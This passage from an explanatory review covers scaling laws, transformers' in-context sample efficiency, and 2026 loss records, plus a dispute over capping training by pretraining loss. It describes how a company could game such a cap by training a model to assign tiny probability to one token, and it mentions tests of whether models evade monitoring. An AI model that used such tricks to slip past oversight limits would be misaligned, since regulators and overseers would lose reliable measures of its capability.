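With α = 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the complexity penalty makes the general method last four times as long, rather than twice. The power law therefore determines how fast the change happens, while the complexity penalty explains why the general method comes first. The researchers fitted α to the models' predictions, not to a measured loss curve, so the good fit does not confirm any particular data exponent.

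The study disputes one finding of Raventós and colleagues, because its own models drifted slowly towards memorising even with many training tasks. But by its formula, the drift could take practically forever when the two predictors give nearly the same answers, because ΔL is then close to zero. Experiments that draw a new function for every prompt, as Garg's main one did, avoid the problem because there is no list of tasks to memorise.

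### Counting the extra examples

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, used this approach to count how many more examples a transformer needs than the best possible learner. Each of their functions takes one number and returns another by adding up waves, as in a Fourier series. For each prompt, a program picks a whole number m from 1 to 10, then adds together a constant, m cosine waves and m sine waves, all with random coefficients, and some noise. The learner has to work out the number of waves and the 3 to 21 coefficients.

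The optimal predictor is Bayesian model averaging. It fits a ridge regression for each possible m, then averages the ten predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its m.

Joo and Klabjan combined three noise levels with three typical sizes of coefficient, which gave nine versions of the task. For each one they trained a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width as Garg's on prompts of 50 examples, then tested it on up to 100. Their main measure is

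ratio = examples the transformer needs / examples the optimum needs

for the same target error. To make targets comparable between versions, they ranked the errors that the transformer itself reached at different prompt lengths, from worst to best. A target at the 0.3 quantile, for instance, is one that 30% of those errors fail to meet.

| Target | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Up to the 0.3 quantile | At most 1.1 |
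| 0.7 quantile | About 1.2 |
| 0.99 quantile | About 1.45 |

The 0.3 quantile took 19 examples on average, so with short prompts the transformer needs few extra examples. At a ratio of 1.45, it needs about 73 examples to match the optimal learner's performance with 50. The measure excludes targets that the transformer failed to reach within 100 examples, and the ratio for those could be much higher.

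Bayesian model averaging takes a lot of computation, so Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformer with three standard methods that choose a single m. For easy targets, the transformer needed no more examples than the best of these methods in any of the nine versions. For hard targets, it did not reach the target in about a fifth of the versions, even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

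The transformer's predictions also stopped getting closer to the optimal ones after a few examples, while those of two of the three standard methods kept getting closer. The transformer's curve looked more like that of a crude average over all ten values of m, which never learns which value is right. This suggests that the transformer does not fully infer the number of waves, though similar curves are weak evidence of how it makes its predictions.

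### How a small error turns into many examples

Above the loss of a predictor that knows the task, a model's loss is the optimal learner's excess loss, R(n) after n examples, plus the model's own excess risk. Joo and Klabjan assume that, beyond some prompt length, the excess risk never drops below a constant Δ. Suppose that the optimal learner needs N examples to reach a target. They prove that the model then needs at least t more, where t is the smallest number for which

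R(N − 1) − R(N + t) > Δ

The extra examples have to lower the optimal learner's loss by enough to make up for the model's added error. Later examples usually lower that loss by less than earlier ones, so the model needs more extra examples to reach stricter targets.

Suppose the optimal learner's loss after n examples is 1/√n, and the model's loss is always 0.05 higher. To reach a loss of 0.2, the optimal learner needs 1/0.2², or 25, examples. The model needs 1/√n to fall to 0.15, which takes 1/0.15², or about 44.4, so it needs 45 examples.

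| Target | Examples the optimum needs | Examples the model needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 45 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| 0.06 | 278 | 10,000 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 400 | Cannot reach it | – |

The model's added error is the same in every row. At a target of 0.5 it hardly matters, but at 0.06 it takes up most of the permitted loss.

The cost also depends on the in-context exponent. If the optimal learner's loss falls as a power of n with exponent a, the ratio at target q is

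(q / (q − Δ))^(1/a)

When the target is twice the added error, this ratio equals 2^(1/a), which is 4 for an exponent of 1/2 but only 2 for an exponent of 1. If the optimal loss falls as e^(−n), the model needs less than one extra example. Joo and Klabjan write that other rates give similar results. The ratio grows in each case, but by very different amounts. Their functions have at most 21 coefficients, so the d/(2n) rule implies an exponent of 1 for long prompts. An exponent of 1/2 therefore probably exaggerates the penalty for these functions.

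### Does the added error ever vanish?

The theorem assumes that the added error persists, so only experiments can provide evidence that it does. In Garg's noise-free task, all the error after 20 pairs is excess risk, and it fell about 33-fold between 20 and 40 pairs. In Wakayama and Suzuki's test with three families of functions, excess risk also fell steeply over the first five examples. The excess risk doesn't look constant in either test, although it could still level off with more examples.

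The ratio can grow even if the added error has no constant floor, as long as that error falls more slowly than the optimal learner's loss. If the added error were always 20% of a loss of 1/√n, the ratio would be 1.2², or 1.44, for every target loss. But the ratio rose in the Fourier experiments, which suggests that the added error made up a growing share of the total. In Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments, the transformer's excess risk likewise shrank more slowly than the Bayesian learner's error.

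The longest prompts in training had 50 examples, and the transformer's error at that length corresponds on average to about the 0.6 quantile. The increase in the ratio from 1.2 to 1.45 therefore mostly reflects performance on prompts longer than any the transformer saw in training. Joo and Klabjan reply that the error curves show no visible break at 50 examples, except in two of the noisier versions, and that the ratio already exceeds 1.1 before that point. Within the training range, then, the transformer still needs more examples than the best learner, but only about 10% to 20% more.

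Joo and Klabjan conclude that larger models and longer training prompts do not remove the inefficiency. They tested this on one of the nine versions, scaling the model's layers, attention heads and width by factors of 0.5, 2 and 3. They separately tried training prompts of 100 and 200 examples. Both changes lowered the excess risk, but it did not fall towards zero as prompts grew longer. The average training loss fell from 1.36 for the smallest model to 0.90 for the largest and was still dropping at the last step, so the experiment did not reach a size at which improvement stops.

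Lowering the added error can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs, even if that error never reaches zero. In the worked case, the optimum needs 100 examples to reach a target of 0.1. A model that adds 0.05 needs 400, while one that adds 0.01 would need 124. Joo and Klabjan argue that such gains would require exponentially more data or computing power, but the growth is not exponential under the power laws they cite. Each halving of the error multiplies the amount needed by a fixed factor, which can be enormous when the exponent is small.

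### How many demonstrations a description is worth

Prompts often describe a task as well as demonstrating it. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of a description as an effective sample size, which is the number of extra demonstrations that could replace the description without changing the predictor's expected error.

They used noisy linear functions with d coefficients. A description gives an approximate value for each coefficient, and its precision c is 1 divided by the variance of the error in those values. With noise of variance 1, the optimal predictor has an error of d/c when it has only the description. If it has t demonstrations and no description, and knows almost nothing about the coefficients beforehand, its error is d/(t − d − 1). The two are equal at

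t = c + d + 1

so a description with a precision of 10 is worth about 16 demonstrations for five coefficients and 21 for ten.

Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers of about the same size as Garg's, including some with descriptions that were wrong 10% of the time. The table gives the value of a description when the prompt contains no demonstrations:

| Coefficients | Precision | Descriptions that are right | Networks | Bayes-optimal |
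|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | All | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 10 | All | 14.3 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 10 | All | 17.8 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 90% | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The networks fall visibly short of the optimal predictor only when the description is both precise and always right. In the five-coefficient case, the error without a description or demonstrations is about 50. A precise description lowers it to 0.49 for the optimal predictor and about 0.7 for the networks. The extra 0.2 is large relative to 0.49, but it would barely show next to the optimal error of 5 for a description with a precision of 1. The same mechanism applies in the worked case above. Long prompts cannot be the cause here because these prompts contain only a description and a question.

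Precision helps much less if the description might be wrong. Without demonstrations, a predictor can't check the description, and even occasional wrong descriptions add a lot of error. When the description is right 90% of the time and there are five coefficients, even a perfectly precise description helps the optimal predictor only as much as about 4.7 demonstrations.

This measure can make a network look better than it is, because Nguyen and colleagues compare each network with its own learning curve. A network that uses demonstrations poorly needs more of them to match a description, which makes the description look more valuable.

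### From small regression models to language models

It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. The small transformers learned from prompts with exactly the same structure as the test prompts, and their loss was the squared error on the outputs, whereas language models learn to predict every token of very mixed text. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks or count them, so their threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 functions has no direct equivalent in language. Joo and Klabjan defend small experiments by citing earlier work in which simplified transformers reproduced the behaviour of optimisation methods on language data. That supports using small models to study optimisation, but it is little evidence of how many extra examples a language model needs.

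The comparison also depends on how well the test tasks match the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear functions. Training on more functions lowered the error when the test functions varied in the same ways as the training functions, but could raise it when the test functions depended on coefficients that had varied little in training. Their measure of how well the training and test functions matched also predicted the errors of ordinary transformers. A language model's efficiency in context therefore probably differs between tasks, and a single ratio such as 1.45 cannot describe it.

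Nguyen and colleagues tested language models on a simpler problem. Each prompt listed numbers scattered around an unknown mean and asked for the next one. Some prompts also included a sentence that estimated the mean and gave a margin of error. The most precise of these sentences helped a Bayesian predictor with the same information as much as about 35 of the listed numbers would. Without written reasoning, none of the five models tested, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, got even a third of that benefit.

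With reasoning, four of six models predicted almost as well as the Bayesian predictor. Its typical error was 9.4, on numbers whose means had a spread of 100, and theirs were within 0.3 of that. To check that the models used the stated margin of error, the team overstated it threefold without changing the estimates' accuracy. The description had been worth about 35 demonstrations to the Bayesian predictor, but was now worth 14, and between 11 and 14 to the three models that had matched it. The small transformers in the regression experiments could not reason in writing, so their ratios are a better guide to a language model's immediate predictions than to answers it works out step by step.

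## Forecasting from the curves: extrapolation tests and changes over time

Developers fit learning curves mainly to plan future training runs. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the core use as dividing a compute budget between model size and data. A forecast from these curves can fail because the formula stops holding beyond the range of the measured runs, or because the developer has since changed its methods and the new run lies on a different curve.

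### Testing a curve on larger runs

A formula with several adjustable constants can follow almost any smooth set of losses, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will forecast well. In a better test, researchers imitate a real forecast by fitting the formula only to the smaller runs and comparing its predictions with the losses of the largest runs. A test that holds back randomly chosen runs is much easier to pass, because most of those runs lie between others used in the fit.

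Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge a scaling law by its extrapolation error, not by its fit to the data used to estimate it. They released a benchmark of 90 tasks for measuring this error.

The two standards can give very different results. The additive formula that Videau and colleagues tested fitted almost perfectly inside the measured range but mispredicted the loss of the larger runs on one grid by 5.2%. At a loss of 2 nats, that is an error of 0.10. On the replication's curve for Chinchilla, going from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers the loss of a very large model by only 0.11, so an error of this size could hide nearly all the benefit of ten times the data. The coupled formula's error was only 0.7%, but at 1 trillion tokens on the same curve, even that equals the drop in loss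 from about 60% more data.

Which formula forecasts best can also depend on how much of the curve researchers hold back. Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula predicted the rest of in-context learning curves better than a power law when both were fitted to the first 5% of the points, but not when fitted to the first 10%.

Some learning curves change slope partway, which a single power law cannot follow. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) added a smooth bend:

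L(n) = E + A·n^(−a)·[1 + (n/d)^(1/f)]^(−bf)

Here d is the amount of data at which the bend occurs, and f sets how gradual the bend is. The exponent changes from a well before the bend to a + b well after it. The formula can include several bends, each of which adds three constants. On a large set of tasks, it extrapolated considerably better than earlier formulas.

No formula can predict a bend that has left no trace in the data. As an invented example, suppose the exponent drops from 0.3 to 0.1 at dataset size d, with f = 0.5. At a hundredth of that size, the bend changes the reducible loss by about 0.001%, far less than the difference in loss that chance produces between two identical runs. If a researcher held back the largest runs as a test, and those were all below the bend, the simple power law would pass.

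A single forecast curve also hides how many other curves would fit about as well, as Mlodozeniec and Frei found. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, therefore forecast a distribution of curves. They trained a transformer on artificial learning curves drawn from a prior. Given the measured points of a real curve, the transformer returns a probability distribution for the loss at larger scales. This is itself in-context learning, with the measured points as demonstrations. The method forecast better than single-curve fits and other Bayesian methods, especially with few points. But its predicted uncertainty depends on the prior, and would be too narrow for a curve with a kind of bend that the artificial curves lacked.

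### More data, a lower curve or a steeper one

Even a correct curve describes only one training method. In the formula L(n) = E + A/n^a, training on more text increases n and moves the loss down the same curve. A better method may lower the whole curve by reducing the coefficient A, or make it steeper by raising the exponent a.

How much data is a lower coefficient worth? Suppose that a new method cuts A by 10%. The old method needs k times as much data to match it, where

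A / (kn)^a = 0.9·A / n^a

k = (1/0.9)^(1/a)

At an exponent of 0.28, k is 1.46, so the new method lowers the loss as much as about 46% more data would. At an exponent of 1/3, it would match the effect of 37% more data, and at 0.1, the effect of using almost three times as much data in total. The value of k does not depend on n, so the method saves the same share of the data in a small experiment as in a large one.

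A higher exponent saves more as the runs get larger. The table compares the 10% cut in the coefficient with a small rise in the exponent, from 0.28 to 0.30. The curves for the two exponents start from the same loss at the size of the first experiment:

| Data, relative to the first experiment | Data saving from a 10% lower coefficient | Data saving from an exponent of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 times | None |
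| 10 | 1.46 times | 1.18 times |
| 100 | 1.46 times | 1.39 times |
| 1,000 | 1.46 times | 1.64 times |
| 10,000 | 1.46 times | 1.93 times |

A developer who tested both methods with 100 times the original data would choose the wrong one for a run with 10,000 times as much. The developer has to test each method at several scales to tell them apart. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, better training lowered the loss curve but left its exponent almost unchanged. If the softmax fixes the exponent at 1/3, as Liu and Gore argue, methods that keep the softmax can change only the coefficient and the floor.

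Some methods do appear to help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for a design that splits a network into specialised parts and uses only some of them for each token. The design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the gain grew steadily between those points, this would equal raising the exponent for compute by about 11%, for example from 0.28 to 0.31. The progress a company measures then depends on the scale at which it compares the old and new methods.

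Training text can matter more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired model designs with public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained a small model on each pair. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer collections cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

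This gain comes mostly from better text, which n does not measure because it is the number of tokens, regardless of quality. Patel and Han also think careful filtering may help large models less. Their factor of 12.0 might therefore shrink at commercial scale, the opposite of what happens in Davidson's example.

They measured performance by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, not by loss. A model tends to predict a test text better if it was trained on similar text, so comparing losses would have favoured some collections over others. Any record of losses from models trained on different text has this problem, including the records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

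### What the loss records of 2026 measured

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5. The losses were measured on the base models, before reinforcement learning, using a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. They therefore show how well each model predicts code, and would probably differ for novels or web pages.

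According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. It began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. At METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted the losses by release date with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The second line is about seven times as steep as the first (0.156 a year compared with 0.022).

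A power law predicts the opposite for a developer that keeps the same method and multiplies its data by the same factor every year. Each increase removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the yearly fall should get smaller. Unless the measurement changed, OpenAI must have increased its data or model size faster than before, improved its methods, or both.

GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 gives a rough idea of how large the change was. The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown. With an exponent of 0.28 and a floor of 0.6, a fall of 0.022 from 0.90 is equivalent to using 1.3 times as much data, and a fall of 0.156 to using 14 times as much. If the floor is 0.3, the same two falls are equivalent to 1.1 and 2.9 times as much. The ratio of the slopes is about seven in both cases, but the difference in data it represents depends heavily on the floor.

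In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with unused computing power available. If so, the slow years were the anomaly, and the steep line would flatten once OpenAI had caught up. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not an established fact. The record alone is not enough to test it, because release dates do not show how much data or compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

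Measurement problems may also contribute. Don't Worry About the Vase reports concerns that the test set is small and that the losses may not have been corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into a hypothetical 3% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 3%, or 0.03 at this level, even if the model predicted the code equally well. That is more than a year of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change would make the early line look too flat and the ratio of seven too large. It could not explain the steep fall in 2026, which came long after GPT-4o.

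Another possible cause is that recent models were trained on a larger share of code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared the losses of 19 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on code, web pages and other text. The three losses correlated strongly, so the choice of text is less of a concern when comparing those models. But OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text in ways that the developers of those models did not.

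In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling study, shared the loss curve of the company's Claude models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models. Anthropic measured the losses on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

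Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, well below outside estimates, and that algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth in compute. The company's loss curve has therefore moved, so forecasts from old fits are too pessimistic. Its published losses do not show whether the coefficient fell or the exponent rose, because distinguishing the two would require testing old and new methods at several scales.

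### The dispute over loss as a measure of capability

Pachocki proposes using loss to limit training as well as to forecast. AI companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not train past a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, and that later methods mostly harness it.

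Kaplan replies that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. The argument uses OpenAI's own losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Faisal gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
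| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's gain over GPT-4o. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates its minimum capability but not its maximum.

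These figures are strong evidence against using loss alone to rank finished models. But the large differences in score at equal loss come from later training, so the figures don't show that loss ranks raw models badly. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer test because neither is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores higher. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

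Ivanov estimated how quickly capability improves when loss stays the same. A formula using the release date and the base model's loss explained 90% of the variation in capability scores among the 19 open-weight models, all reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (52%, interval: 35% to 75%) did not depend on a lower loss.

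If the result held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could slow progress by at most half. Ivanov doubts it would hold exactly, since a company that could not lower its loss would put more effort into later training. The sample also leaves out the change from ordinary to reasoning models, which added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

The mismatch also appears in trends over time. METR found a sharp break in OpenAI's losses, but two indices of capability show no break. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss scores each prediction separately, given the correct preceding text. On a benchmark, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and has to build on its own earlier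 ones, including any mistakes. METR published the hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

Another objection to a limit on loss is that companies could game it by making a model's loss look *higher* than its real ability would suggest. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives such text a probability of zero.

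A company could make the trick harder to spot by training its model to give one particular token a probability of one in a billion. The loss would then be 20.7 nats each time that token appears. If the token makes up a thousandth of the test text, the average loss would rise by about 0.02 nats, which would cancel a year of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would catch crude tricks, but that some cases would be unclear, such as a new tokenizer or a training goal other than predicting the next token.

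They also warn that companies could keep discovering better methods without using them, then improve their models very quickly if the limit were lifted or broken. They still favour a limit on loss as one part of a wider set of rules. Kaplan would replace it with a measure of capability once all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

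### Does a lower pretraining loss mean better learning from the prompt?

That dispute is about capability in general. A narrower question is whether models with lower pretraining loss also need fewer demonstrations. Larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from demonstrations, but they also had lower losses, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of loss from the effect of size.

In 2022, Xie and colleagues reported that on GINC, their artificial data set, larger transformers learned better from the prompt than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Loss therefore did not determine in-context ability, even among models of one type trained on one kind of text. The researchers measured accuracy, but not how many examples each model needed to reach a given level of accuracy.

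Models with equal losses can differ in this way because the loss is an average over all tokens. In an invented example, one model has a loss of 2.6 nats on the first half of each document and 2.4 on the second, while another has 2.8 and 2.2. Both average 2.5, but the second model's loss falls three times as much from the first half to the second.

Lists of demonstrations are also rare in ordinary text. If they made up a thousandth of all tokens, reducing the loss on them by one nat would lower the average loss by only 0.001 nats. The prompts in GINC are an extreme case, since the joins between examples make the prompts improbable under the training distribution. Two models can predict that distribution equally well and still make different predictions on such prompts.

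Loss can also fall without better in-context learning. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens stopped growing early in training, while the loss itself kept falling. In Cagnetta and Christensen's experiments, further pretraining made in-context learning of new topics worse.

Among Joo and Klabjan's small transformers, lower training loss went with smaller excess risk. But these models were trained only on examples for in-context learning, so their training loss was itself an average over the in-context learning curve. A language model's training loss is an average over all its training text, and demonstrations are a small and unknown part of that text.

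To test this directly, researchers would train language models of several sizes on the same text and stop each one at the same validation loss. They would then give the models tasks for which the best learner is known and count how many demonstrations each model needs to reach the same error. Repeating the test at several losses would show how much of the difference comes from loss and how much from size.
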